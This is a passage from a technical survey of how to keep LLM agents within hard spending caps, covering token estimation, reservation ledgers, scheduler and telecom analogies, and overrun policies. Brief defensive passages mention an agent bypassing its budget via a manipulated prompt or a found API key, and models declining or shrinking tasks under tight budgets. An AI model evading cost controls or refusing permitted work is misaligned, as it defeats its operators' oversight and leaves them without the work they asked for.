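Khan compared the estimates for Anthropic with counts from the company's token-counting service. One set of 178 samples and another of 243, from three separate tests, contained no undercounts. On the difficult prompts in these tests, the estimate was at least 2.32 times the true count, and in the extreme case the reservation was 9.97 times what was needed. With a margin of 2.0, the estimate for the nested schemas that produced the 1.88 undercount would have been only 1.06 times the true count, so the later tests apparently included nothing as hard as the worst known case. Even if the 243 samples were random draws from an agent's work, they would not rule out a true failure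 rate of about 1.2%.

An undercount doesn't always cause an overrun, because most responses stop well before the output cap. The typical call leaves $0.0975 of its output reservation unused, enough to pay for 32,500 unexpected input tokens. This may explain why Khan saw no overspending in 75 runs with margins from 1.0 to 3.0. As the margin rose, the share of reserved money that the agent actually spent fell from 60.1% to 30.4%. Because none of the runs overspent, they don't show how large the margin has to be.

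Khan compares three ways to estimate the input:

| Estimator | Reservation divided by actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte length with a fixed margin | mean 6.20, median 2.51 (5,190 calls) | negligible |
| Adaptive byte length | median 2.11 (100 prompts) | negligible |
| Direct token counting | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 939 to 1,749 ms on average |

Khan summarises the fixed margin as reserving four to six times the actual cost. The main results give a mean ratio of 6.2, although one passage calls this figure a median. The median is much lower than the mean, so a minority of calls with very large reservations must account for much of the excess. If the estimate for the example call is 40,000 tokens before doubling, the program reserves $0.24 for input and $0.12 for output. The total of $0.36 is 2.5 times the actual $0.1425, close to Khan's median. At the mean ratio, the program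 would reserve $0.88 for the same call. Such large reservations make it refuse later calls that would have fit within the budget.

The adaptive version did not undercount on any of its 100 prompts, but a 3% failure rate could still produce no failures in a sample of that size. Counting tokens directly through the provider's service would add one to two minutes to a run of 70 calls.

The ratio of 1.0 to 1.1 for direct counting won't apply to every agent, because an exact input count doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output. For the example call, the program would still have to reserve $0.24, or 1.7 times the actual cost. A ratio near 1 is possible only if the output is a small part of the cost or usually comes close to its cap.

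### Hidden reasoning and the output cap

According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, the output cap covers hidden reasoning, though Khan believes it doesn't. If Khan were right, an action could cost far more than its upper bound, because hidden reasoning can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text.

The $0.24 bound already includes reasoning for both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, `max_output_tokens` limits all the tokens that the model generates, including reasoning. OpenAI charges for reasoning at the output rate and lists the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on reasoning and response text combined, and Anthropic also counts reasoning that it doesn't return.

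A change in OpenAI's parameters may have contributed to the confusion between the tokens customers pay for and the tokens they receive. Atty explained for OpenAI, in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, that the old `max_tokens` setting had described both. The two numbers stopped matching with the o1 models, which generated reasoning that customers never saw. OpenAI required a new parameter for these models so that older software wouldn't treat one number as the other. A program that measures cost by counting the visible text still makes that mistake, regardless of the cap.

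Khan treats OpenAI's effort setting and Anthropic's `budget_tokens` as limits that the provider enforces, but both are weaker than the output cap. OpenAI describes effort as a guide to how much the model reasons, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the token budget "a target rather than a strict cap". When a model reasons between tool calls, that budget can exceed `max_tokens` because it covers several stretches of reasoning. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, adds that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects requests with `budget_tokens`. A developer who needs a hard limit should therefore set the output cap first and use the effort setting only to influence typical costs.

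AWS also warns that Sonnet 5 reasons by default in requests that Sonnet 4.6 would have answered without reasoning. A developer who switches models without changing anything else can therefore start paying for reasoning. An estimate based on the old average output could then be far too low, but a bound based on the output cap still holds once the developer updates the prices.

Lowering the effort partway through a run can also raise the cost. Anthropic includes the effort level in the prompt, so changing it prevents cached text from being reused. By Khan's account, reading cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, so 40,000 cached tokens cost $0.012 instead of $0.12. The lower effort would have to save 7,200 output tokens to make up the difference. A bound calculated at the full input price would still hold here, unlike one that relied on the cache discount.

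The main drawback of a cap that includes reasoning is that the model can use it up before writing an answer. OpenAI warns that the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning, so the example agent could spend $0.24 on a call and receive no answer. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At the example's prices, a cap of 25,000 tokens raises the bound to $0.495 per call, so $10.00 covers 20 calls at the maximum cost instead of 41.

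OpenAI rejects any output cap below 20,000 tokens on requests that trigger compaction, which shortens a long conversation history. At $15 per million output tokens, the program has to set aside at least $0.30 for the output of such a request, so it can't lower the cap to fit a smaller balance.

Khan also lists Google's Gemini models among those whose reasoning exceeds the cap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules don't establish how Google's caps work, but developers can check a Gemini model's usage records against its caps, using a low cap and problems that need long reasoning. A single request billed above the cap would show that the cap isn't a sound upper bound. Repeated requests billed below it would be some evidence that the bound holds, but not proof.

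### Forecasts of token use

Researchers have tried to predict the actual cost of calls and tasks, which is usually much less than the upper bound. These predictions help with planning but are too unreliable to serve as bounds.

Bai and colleagues gave coding agents one worked example and asked them to divide each task into stages and estimate how many tokens each stage would use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens had the highest correlation with actual use. Input tokens were harder to predict for almost every model. Forecasts of input stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens, so they were furthest off on the runs most likely to exceed a budget.

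Forecasting also costs money, since the agent has to inspect the code first. Sonnet 4.5 spent 32% of the task's cost on its forecast, GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the task's cost. At Sonnet 4.5's ratio, forecasting the $4.85 task above would use about $1.55 of the $10.00 cap.

Human judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to token use. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens used on tasks with experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need, and found a rank correlation of 0.32. Of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

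Ouyang and colleagues tested how well models estimate the uncertainty in their forecasts of token use. They collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks and asked for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. Before a task began, the models' ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. A statistical forecaster trained on earlier runs reached 82.0%, with ranges about twice as wide. Some of the misses were presumably runs that used fewer tokens than expected, which would not threaten a budget. Even so, a probabilistic bound depends on its stated probability being accurate, and neither set of ranges reached 90%.

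Forecasts improve once the agent has started work. After each completed call, the trained forecaster predicted how many tokens were still to come, and its ranges contained the actual number 91.2% of the time. Its typical error was on average 27.8% smaller than that of the best competing method, although it had been slightly larger before the work started. The forecaster needs training data from similar work. On a new kind of task, its errors were initially larger than those of the models' own forecasts, but they became smaller after it was trained on 20 examples.

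*Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts the cost of a single query from a small model's internal activity as it reads the prompt, and uses the prediction to choose which larger model should answer. This reduced spending without losing accuracy on eight of nine datasets, and the predictions were most useful for reasoning models, whose output length varies widely. A wrong prediction in routing sends a query to a needlessly expensive model, which is a much smaller problem than exceeding a hard cap.

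Using a forecast to set the output cap can still make a hard limit less wasteful. Suppose a forecaster expects 95% of responses to a certain kind of request to stay under 3,000 tokens. Capping output at 3,000 tokens lowers the maximum cost of a call from $0.24 to $0.165, so $10.00 covers 60 calls at their maximum cost instead of 41. If the forecast is too low, more responses are cut off and need another paid attempt, but no call costs more than the amount reserved for it.

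## Reserving budget before an action and settling afterwards

An upper bound on an action's cost protects the cap only if the program reserves that amount before the action and holds it while the action runs. The program settles the reservation afterwards.

### The procedure and its ledger

1. The program calculates the most that the action can cost.
2. It compares this bound with what is left of the cap after all settled costs and existing reservations.
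3. If the bound fits, the program sets that amount aside. Otherwise it refuses the action. The comparison and the deduction have to be one indivisible operation, or another call could claim the same money in between.
4. The action runs.
5. The program reads the meter.
6. It charges the measured cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the available balance.
7. It records the result under the reservation's own identifier, so that a repeated message can't settle the same reservation twice.

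The ledger below records three calls by the example agent. Call 1 is the typical call. Call 2 fails before the request leaves the agent's machine. Call 3 times out, and the program can't determine whether the provider charged for it.

| Entry | Change | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Open the account | | $10.00 |
| Reserve for call 1 | −$0.24 | $9.76 |
| Settle call 1 at $0.1425 | +$0.0975 | $9.8575 |
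| Reserve for call 2 | −$0.24 | $9.6175 |
| Release call 2, which never started | +$0.24 | $9.8575 |
| Reserve for call 3 | −$0.24 | $9.6175 |
| Charge call 3 in full, outcome unknown | $0 | $9.6175 |

This bookkeeping takes almost no time. In Khan's implementation each operation took less than 200 nanoseconds, while a model call usually takes seconds.

### Refusing a call that would have fitted

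With $9.80 spent, the program refuses another typical call because the upper bound on the call's cost, $0.24, is more than the remaining $0.20, even though the call would have brought the total to only $9.9425.

A program that checks only measured spending has the opposite problem. It allows the same call with $0.01 left, which brings the total to $10.1325, or $10.23 if the response uses all 8,000 tokens it is allowed.

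When an agent reserves an upper bound on each action's cost, any error leaves money unspent, and the amount depends on how far the bounds exceed the real costs. Khan added this procedure to Rig, an agent framework written in the programming language Rust, and gave it 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The program served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. An average call cost about $0.0018, so the full five cents would have paid for 27 tasks, and roughly five of the refusals were unnecessary. The reservations were 5.64 times the actual costs, so an average call needed a reservation of about $0.0104, slightly more than the $0.0096 that was left.

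### Admission tests in a scheduler

Operating systems apply the same kind of test to processor time. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes a mode in which each task declares a runtime and a period, for example 10 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. The kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts a new task only while

sum of (runtime / period) < 0.95 × *M*,

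where *M* is the number of processors and 0.95 is the default share that such tasks may use. On one processor, a task that needs 50 milliseconds in every 100 and another that needs 20 in every 50 add up to 0.9. A third task that needs 10 in every 100 would raise the sum to 1.0, so the kernel rejects it.

On a single processor, all tasks meet their deadlines if and only if this sum is at most 1, provided that each deadline falls at the end of the task's period and the kernel always runs the task with the earliest deadline.

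With several processors, tasks can fit within the total capacity and still miss deadlines. For example, four processors might run one task that needs 100 milliseconds in every 100 and four tasks that each need 1 millisecond in every 99. Together the tasks need about 1.04 processors, far below the limit of 3.8. If all five start together, the short tasks have earlier deadlines and occupy all four processors for the first millisecond. The long task then finishes at 101 milliseconds, one millisecond after its deadline. Engineers call this Dhall's effect. Keeping the total within capacity still limits how late a task can finish, but for these tasks the formula in the Linux kernel documentation allows almost 250 milliseconds. Assigning every task permanently to one processor makes the test exact again, applied to each processor separately.

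A dollar cap is simpler to enforce because any remaining dollar can pay for any call at any time, so comparing one sum with the cap is enough to keep spending within it. Such a check is not enough when a run also has a deadline, because one call may finish too late even if the calls of several agents fit within a model server's total capacity.

Two of the kernel's conditions apply directly to agents. The declared runtime must be at least the task's worst-case execution time, just as a reservation must be at least the cost of the call. The kernel also does not let these tasks fork (start copies of themselves), because a copy would use processor time that the test didn't count. An agent that can start other agents outside the budget program would break its spending limit in the same way.

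### Prepaid telephone accounts

Mobile operators reserve credit and settle the charge afterwards whenever a prepaid customer makes a call or uses data. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), the internet standard also known as RFC 8506, specifies how. A server keeps the customer's account. A client in the network equipment that delivers the service measures use and can cut the service off.

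The protocol distinguishes requested, granted and used units, which can be seconds, bytes, money or something specific to the service. Suppose data costs $1 per megabyte and the customer has $10. The client requests units, and the server reserves $2 and grants two megabytes. When the customer has used them, the client reports the usage and requests more. The server deducts $2, reserves another $2 and grants two more megabytes. If the customer stops after using half a megabyte of the new grant, the client sends a final report, and the server deducts $0.50 and returns the remaining $1.50.

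A grant can also have a time limit, after which the client has to report and ask again even if units are left. The server runs its own timer for each session, so money doesn't stay reserved forever after a client disappears. An agent's budget needs a similar timer, since a crashed agent would otherwise leave its last reservation in place.

When the account is nearly empty, the server can mark a grant as the last one. Once the customer has used it up, the client ends the service, redirects the customer to a top-up page, or restricts access to a few permitted destinations. A budget program could likewise warn an agent that its next call is its last, so the agent can use it to save its work.

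The operator also decides in advance what the client does if it can't reach the server:

- TERMINATE, the default, ends the service when no answer arrives in time.
- RETRY_AND_TERMINATE tries another server first and ends the service if that fails too.
- CONTINUE tries another server if one is available and otherwise provides the service anyway.

An agent's developer faces the same choice when the program that holds the budget can't be reached. A hard limit requires one of the first two settings, because under CONTINUE the agent could keep spending past the limit.

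The protocol doesn't by itself keep a customer within a grant. Bertz and colleagues state that the reported use may exceed the granted amount, so the limit depends on the client cutting the service off in time. They also require grants to be safe against price changes, so if a higher rate is about to take effect, the server should size the grant as if the customer will use all of it at that rate. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and in the ledger above, settling call 1 twice would return $0.0975 that the agent had already spent. To handle repeated messages, Bertz and colleagues recommend that only one part of the system look for duplicates.

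### Why small grants waste less and risk less

Granting units in small amounts reduces both the money that is reserved but unused during an action and the amount at risk if the client stops reporting. The table applies this to the typical call, whose input costs a fixed $0.12 at the start and whose output grows one token at a time to 1,500.

| Output tokens per grant | Reserved at the start | Grants needed | Reserved but unused at the end |
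|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $0.24 | 1 | $0.0975 |
| 1,000 | $0.135 | 2 | $0.0075 |
| 200 | $0.123 | 8 | $0.0015 |

With grants of 1,000 tokens, the call that the program refused with $0.20 left can start, because $0.135 fits within the remaining budget. The call ends up costing $0.1425. If the response were longer, the program would have to stop it after 5,333 output tokens, when the $0.20 runs out. If the connection broke partway through, the unreported output could cost at most $0.015, the value of one grant, instead of $0.12.

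Small grants need more messages. Many of them at once can also cause what Bertz and colleagues call credit fragmentation, in which several small reservations on one account each tie up money that another service could use. Their remedy is a credit pool. Each kind of unit gets a multiplier based on its price, and the client asks for more credit when

*C*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub> + … + *C*<sub>*n*</sub>*M*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ *S*,

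where *C* is the amount used of each kind, *M* its multiplier and *S* the total in the pool. For the example agent, the multipliers could be 3 for input tokens and 15 for output tokens, which makes one unit of the pool worth a millionth of a dollar. A worst-case call then needs 240,000 units and a typical call uses 142,500. Input that turns out shorter than expected leaves more of the pool for output.

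Most agent developers can't use small grants within a single response, because they set the output cap when they send the request. To extend a response that stopped at 1,000 tokens, the agent has to send a new request containing the original prompt and the text so far. Without caching, the new request's 41,000 input tokens add $0.123, which raises the cost of the complete response from $0.1425 to $0.2655. Small grants within a response therefore make sense mainly for a company that runs the model itself. Any developer can practically use small grants across a whole run. For example, a central ledger could grant an agent $1.00 of its $10.00 budget at a time, so a machine that failed would tie up at most $1.00.

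### When nobody knows whether the action ran

Settlement is easy when a usage record arrives. After a timeout or a crash, the program has to handle the reservation without a record of whether the provider did the work. Zhang's *Agent libOS* has the most explicit rules for this.

Before an operation, *Agent libOS* can either run a preflight check, which reserves no budget, or make a durable reservation, which records the maximum the operation may use and survives a crash. The program writes the reservation and a statement of what it is about to do in a single database transaction, so that either both records exist or neither does. Just before contacting the provider, it rechecks that its permissions and the target are valid. After the operation, it classifies the outcome and then settles the reservation.

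If the program crashes, it uses these records to decide what happened when it restarts:

- If there is no record of an intended action, the program never contacted the provider.
- If there is a record and the program can establish that the request never went out, it releases the reservation.
- If the request may have gone out, it treats the outcome as unknown. When no better measurement is available, it charges the maximum.

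According to Zhang, a timeout, a missing response or a dead process is never evidence that nothing happened. The program also doesn't simply repeat the action in these cases, since it could then happen twice. If the provider supports receipts, the program may request one and use it to settle.

Suppose five of the example agent's calls time out. If the provider completed and billed all five at the typical cost, releasing the reservations would leave $0.7125 unrecorded, and the final bill could exceed the cap by that amount. If the provider billed nothing, charging the maximum would waste $1.20 of the budget, or 12% of the cap. Enforcing a hard limit requires charging the maximum despite this possible waste. Khan's program does the same, charging the whole reservation when a call fails.

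Under the telephone standard, by contrast, a server that detects a failure during a session ends the session and returns the reserved units to the customer. That may suit an operator, which loses only the price of a service it provides itself, but an agent's developer must still pay whatever the provider billed.

*Agent libOS* reserves one model call and a maximum number of tokens, and it counts retries as part of that call. Zhang notes that its counters therefore don't match the number of requests sent or the amount billed. The system doesn't cap spending directly, so a developer who wants a dollar limit would have to add prices and include every permitted retry in the reservation.

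### Where the check should sit

The check can run in the agent's own software, at the provider, or in a gateway, which is a server that receives the agent's requests and forwards them to the provider. The check's location affects what information it can use and how the agent could bypass it.

In its account of TokenOps, its cost-control system, Microsoft argues for checking spending close to the agent. A gateway typically counts spending by API key, the password that identifies a customer's software to the provider. But a run can use several keys, providers and machines, and a gateway can't link those requests to one another. In TokenOps, a thin layer of code around every model call attaches the run's identifier and checks a ledger shared by the whole run. While testing it, Microsoft found that two agents in separate processes each kept their own count, so a $2 cap would have allowed $4.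 Moving the count into the shared ledger fixed this.

One TokenOps policy is an admission test. If the next call's worst-case usage exceeds the remaining budget, the policy lowers the call's output cap or stops the run. Another policy switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt once about 80% of the budget is used.

How TokenOps reads the ledger determines whether these policies give a hard limit. By default, it reads a local copy of the run's spending and updates the shared ledger after the call. The copy can be out of date, so the limit is soft when several processes spend at once. A strict setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. Even then, checking the budget and reserving part of it must happen in one operation. In Microsoft's sample code, the check and the ledger entry are separate steps, so two calls could both pass the check before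 either is recorded, unless the ledger checks again.

Compared with no cost control, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 in 27 trials and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96% (all but one). These figures don't show whether the cheaper runs produced equally good answers.

Amazon Web Services is more concerned with agents that evade the check. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, which a program should check before each call instead of sending alerts afterwards. It applies cost controls at a gateway outside the agent's control loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't make the agent bypass its budget. Microsoft likewise doesn't let the language model decide whether the agent should stop.

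The two recommendations are compatible. Code around the model call enforces the limit regardless of what the agent writes, but an agent that can run commands might find the API key on its machine and call the provider directly. If only the gateway holds the key, every request has to pass through the gateway. The code around the call can still attach the run's identifier so that the gateway charges the right budget.

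Providers are in the strongest position to enforce limits, because the customer's software can't bypass them and only they can stop a response at an exact token. Khan points out that providers' spending limits are too coarse for most agents, since these limits generally apply to a whole account or workspace and can't cover spending across several providers. Khan recommends using them as an overall cap, with a separate budget for each agent within it.

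### Refusing before the call compared with checking after it

Khan tested how much the timing of the check matters, using an agent stuck in a retry loop, a case from the catalogue of incidents. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of $0.02. Khan's program, which refuses a call in advance if its reservation doesn't fit the remaining budget, exceeded the cap in none of 30 runs. Five other tools exceeded it in all 30. Three of them limited the number of steps, and the other two, a function that adds up costs and the LiteLLM gateway, checked spending after each call.

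The 30 runs show how the mechanisms work, but they are weak statistical evidence because Khan set the model's randomness to zero and the repeats were almost identical. A system that checks the total only after each call will exceed the cap in any run that continues long enough, unless the spending lands exactly on the cap.

A separate test used a smaller cap of $0.0054, with ten runs for each combination of tool and provider. Step limits gave the worst results. CrewAI, an agent framework set to stop after five iterations, spent 1,395% of the cap, or about 7.5 cents, with Claude Haiku 4.5. With OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o mini, the same setting used only 80% of the cap. A step limit controls spending only if the developer calculates it from the most that the steps can cost, as with the 19-step limit earlier. Runs may also end before they reach the step limit, as all ten CrewAI runs did when a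 Llama model on the service Groq made malformed tool calls that caused errors.

The same test helps separate the effect of timing from that of the estimator. The table gives average spending as a share of the $0.0054 cap.

| When the program checks | Estimator | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 on Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the call, cost function | none | 116% | 168% | 113% |
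| After the call, LiteLLM | none | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Before the call, Python version | coarse | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Before the call, Rust version | length of the whole request | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Checking the budget before acting did not help when the estimate was too low. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Python version spent exactly as much as the tools that checked afterwards, and on Groq it spent more. The Rust version ran in different test software, so the last two rows differ in more than the estimator. But the four-line Python counter that matched Khan's program in the single-agent runs used the same estimator as the Rust version, which suggests that the estimator, not the programming language, made the difference.

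A good estimator doesn't help a program that checks its budget only after each call, because the program makes the call without first checking what it could cost. Ye and Tan's framework overran its token budget when it measured each call only afterwards. But when Khan ran the framework with a check before every call, under a $0.02 cap, it admitted one call and refused the second, as Khan's program did.

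The 0% in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the Rust version refused every call to Claude Haiku 4.5 and did no work. In separate runs without a cap, the same model stopped by itself after three steps, having spent 66% of the $0.0054. The refusals may therefore have blocked a task that would have fitted within that amount.

The small cap also exaggerates the harm from late checks. At 168% of the cap, the overspending was less than half a cent, and it came from a single call. The example agent's most expensive call is 2.4% of its $10.00 cap, so a late check would do far less harm there.

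## Handling actions and runs that go over

The program needs a rule for what to do when an action uses more than it had reserved, or when a run reaches its cap before the agent has finished.

| Response | When it suits | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The agent or its operator still has time to change the plan | None, because the agent can ignore it |
| Degrade | The task has optional parts, or a cheaper way to do them | Slows spending without stopping it |
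| Pause | The budget refills or a person can raise it, and the work can wait | Stops spending, perhaps slightly late |
| Stop at a safe point | A half-finished change would do damage or waste the work | Holds if the program kept back enough to get there |
| Stop at once | Carrying on is worse than anything left half done | Holds to within one step |

One run can use several of these. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80% of the budget. With a $10.00 cap, that leaves $2.00, enough for eight calls if each reaches its maximum cost.

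### Telling the agent how much is left

The mildest response is to tell the agent its remaining budget and let it adjust. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown that the server inserts into the conversation so that the model can pace its work. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

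The countdown counts new text once, but the provider charges for the whole history again at every call, so the countdown doesn't track the bill. Without caching, ten calls that each resend 40,000 tokens cost $1.20 in input, and the countdown includes none of those tokens.

A warning can also do harm, because the model may decline the task, shrink it or stop early if the budget looks far too small. Anthropic gives the example of 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours. It advises developers to measure ordinary use first and start with a budget that covers 99% of past tasks.

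Models often don't keep to token limits stated in a prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens when asked to reason for at most 256, and 735 when the limit was 1,024. The length depended mainly on the problem, and accuracy hardly changed.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small models 32,000 output tokens per programming problem and asked them to spend at most 8,000 on reasoning. The request substantially reduced reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens in only one model, from 36% of responses to 22%, and made another model worse. When the prompt instead asked for brief thoughts on a few aspects, such as inputs and edge cases, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that ran out of tokens before answering fell from 21.4% to 3.6%,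 with similar accuracy. But the same prompt lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B, which rarely ran out, by at least 17 percentage points.

An agent may use its budget badly even when it knows exactly how much is left. The benchmark *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) gave models six problems at a time with one shared budget, set at 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. In half of the tests, the models worked as agents, with a budget of tool actions and a running reminder of how many were left. The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budget levels, then calculated in hindsight the best way to divide the shared budget.

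For six leading models, this division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other, though hindsight makes it a very demanding standard. An equal split of the larger token budget also beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both figures). But this comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeded within its share.

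The order of the problems gives more direct evidence of poor allocation. In the tests without tools, the order was random, yet every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels. With the smaller budget, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output that the researchers could attribute to a specific problem on the first one.

Giving the models tools and a visible balance didn't solve this. Four of the models changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, but GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Wang and colleagues then made three models try every problem once before taking a second action on any problem. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 problems out of six to 4.10, but lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. A fixed rule for dividing the work therefore needs testing on the kind of task the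 agent will do.

### A 90% saving that the cap does not explain

Ye and Tan report that budgets had a much larger effect in a coding experiment. One agent wrote a program, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each of 70 problems twice, once with limits and once with far looser limits.

| | Limited | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 50,000 | none |
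| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Prompts mention the budget | yes | no |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens, but on average they used only 7% of their cap. The reported variance of 10.1 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. Among 70 values, none can be more than about 8.3 standard deviations from the average, so no limited run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, and the 50,000-token cap never stopped a run.

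The saving must therefore come from the other differences. The limited agents had half as many rounds, at most six model calls and different prompts. The prompts mentioned the cap, which may have acted as a warning, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the others. In the comparison group, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the difference.

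The limited agents solved five fewer problems. The *p*-value of 0.13 means that a gap at least this large would occur in 13% of such experiments if the limits had no effect on success. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from 16 percentage points worse to 2 better, so the result doesn't show that the limits were harmless. A test of the cap itself would need to give both groups the same prompts and the same number of rounds.

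### Doing less, or doing it more cheaply

A program can degrade the work by switching to a cheaper model, shortening answers or reducing reasoning. Ye and Tan compared three levels of reasoning on 50 logic puzzles. Success fell from 86% with medium reasoning to 70% with none. However, the agents without reasoning also had 30 seconds per puzzle instead of 90, and 26% of their attempts timed out, compared with 10%. Timeouts rose by 16 points, as much as success fell, so the shorter deadline could explain the whole drop.

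Tightening a token limit reduces accuracy more for some models than for others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reduced the token budgets of six models in steps, down to 1,000 tokens. Without a limit, the models' average use ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially as budgets shrank, but models that reasoned concisely without a limit tended to lose less. A developer who expects to tighten limits during a run is therefore safer starting with a concise model.

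A program can also drop the less important parts of a task. Real-time engineers study this as mixed-criticality scheduling, in which tasks of different importance share a processor. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, proposed giving each task several worst-case times, each with a different level of confidence. The lowest might be the longest time measured in ordinary tests, and the highest might come from a detailed analysis of the code. Engineers check deadlines with the most cautious times when a task's failure could destroy an aircraft, but can use the measured times when failure is only inconvenient.

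In three avionics systems, the enforced time limits averaged 21.4%, 71.5% and 33.9% above the longest measured times. Vestal calculated that using cautious time estimates only where necessary would let the processors handle 11%, 2% and 2% more work. In the second and third systems, the gain would rise to 42% and 59% if the scheduler also split the more important tasks into shorter, more frequent slices. The engineers had not collected the data for this purpose, so Vestal assumed some of the estimates and called the results suggestive.

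Later researchers let the system change modes while it runs, as Burns and Davis (2022) describe in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of the field. In the simplest version, each important task has an ordinary and a cautious estimate. The system starts in a normal mode that guarantees every task's deadline. If an important task runs past its ordinary estimate, the system drops the lesser tasks and guarantees deadlines only for the important ones, provided they stay within their cautious estimates.

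Burns, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems*, give an example in which three jobs must finish within 10 units of time and the two important ones run first.

| Job | Ordinary estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Important job A | 1 | 3 |
| Important job B | 3 | 5 |
| Lesser job | 4 | none |

If both important jobs overrun, they take 8 units and leave too little time for the lesser job. If only job B overruns, the three jobs take 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 units and all finish on time. In that case, dropping the lesser job at the first overrun would discard work that could have finished on time.

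Engineers have also objected that lesser tasks still matter and that a system needs a way back to normal mode. Burns and Davis consider these objections partly misplaced, because in a well-built safety system an overrun may be only a theoretical possibility that engineers allow for in a proof. But they accept that overruns may happen in less critical systems, such as some car systems. Gentler options include finishing jobs that have started, running lesser tasks less often or for a shorter time, and abandoning the least important first. Burns and colleagues scale the response to the number of overruns. A system might give full service through the first three, skip individual jobs for the next three, and reduce service only after that.

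Another option, the bailout protocol, treats an overrun as a loan. Other tasks repay it by finishing early or not running, after which the system returns to normal. Suppose the example agent's program plans $0.15 for each call and one call costs $0.24. The loan is $0.09, and each later call at the typical cost repays $0.0075, so 12 such calls clear it. This works under a lifetime cap because the repayment comes from money already planned within the cap.

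Dropping optional work can't recover money the agent has already spent on it. Suppose a task has a hard cap of $10.00 and 40 essential calls, which typically cost $0.15 each, or $6.00 in total, but could cost up to $9.60. If the agent first spends the other $4.00 on optional work, the whole job could need $13.60. A program can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost of all remaining essential calls. This leaves $0.40 for optional work at first, and $2.20 after 20 essential calls at the typical cost.

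### Pausing until the budget refills

The Linux scheduler described earlier gives a task a fixed amount of processor time in every period. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a mechanism called the Constant Bandwidth Server keeps each task to its amount. For a task with 10 milliseconds in every 100, it works as follows:

1. The task starts with 10 milliseconds of remaining runtime and a deadline 100 milliseconds away.
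2. The kernel subtracts the time that the task spends running.
3. When the remaining runtime reaches zero or less, the kernel suspends the task until its deadline.
4. At the deadline, the kernel adds 10 milliseconds to the remaining runtime and moves the deadline 100 milliseconds later.

The kernel updates the remaining runtime only at regular ticks or when the task leaves the processor, so it can detect an overrun late. If the task has run for 11 milliseconds by then, its remaining runtime is −1. The refill adds 10, so the task gets 9 milliseconds in the next period and 20 over the two periods, which is exactly its share. A task can't save up time by sleeping, because it gets only 10 milliseconds if it wakes after its deadline.

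A daily allowance can carry debt forward in the same way. Suppose an agent may spend $1.00 a day and its program checks the total only after each call. The last call could bring the day's spending to almost $1.24. If every day started with a fresh $1.00, 30 days could cost nearly $37.20. Deducting each day's excess from the next day's allowance keeps the 30-day total below $30.24, because only the last day's excess remains unpaid.

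A lifetime cap has no next allowance from which to deduct an overrun. If an agent spends $10.24 against a $10.00 cap, recording a debt of $0.24 doesn't recover the money. A developer who releases a lifetime cap in daily amounts can make them add up to $9.76, which leaves $0.24 for an overrun on the last day.

Resetting the usage counters erases any record of an overrun. Docker describes the budget in its agent software as a ceiling for one session, and each new session gets a new budget. The software keeps the counters in memory, so restarting its server also resets them, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation. An agent that keeps crashing and restarting could therefore use the same budget repeatedly. A lifetime cap requires counters that persist across restarts.

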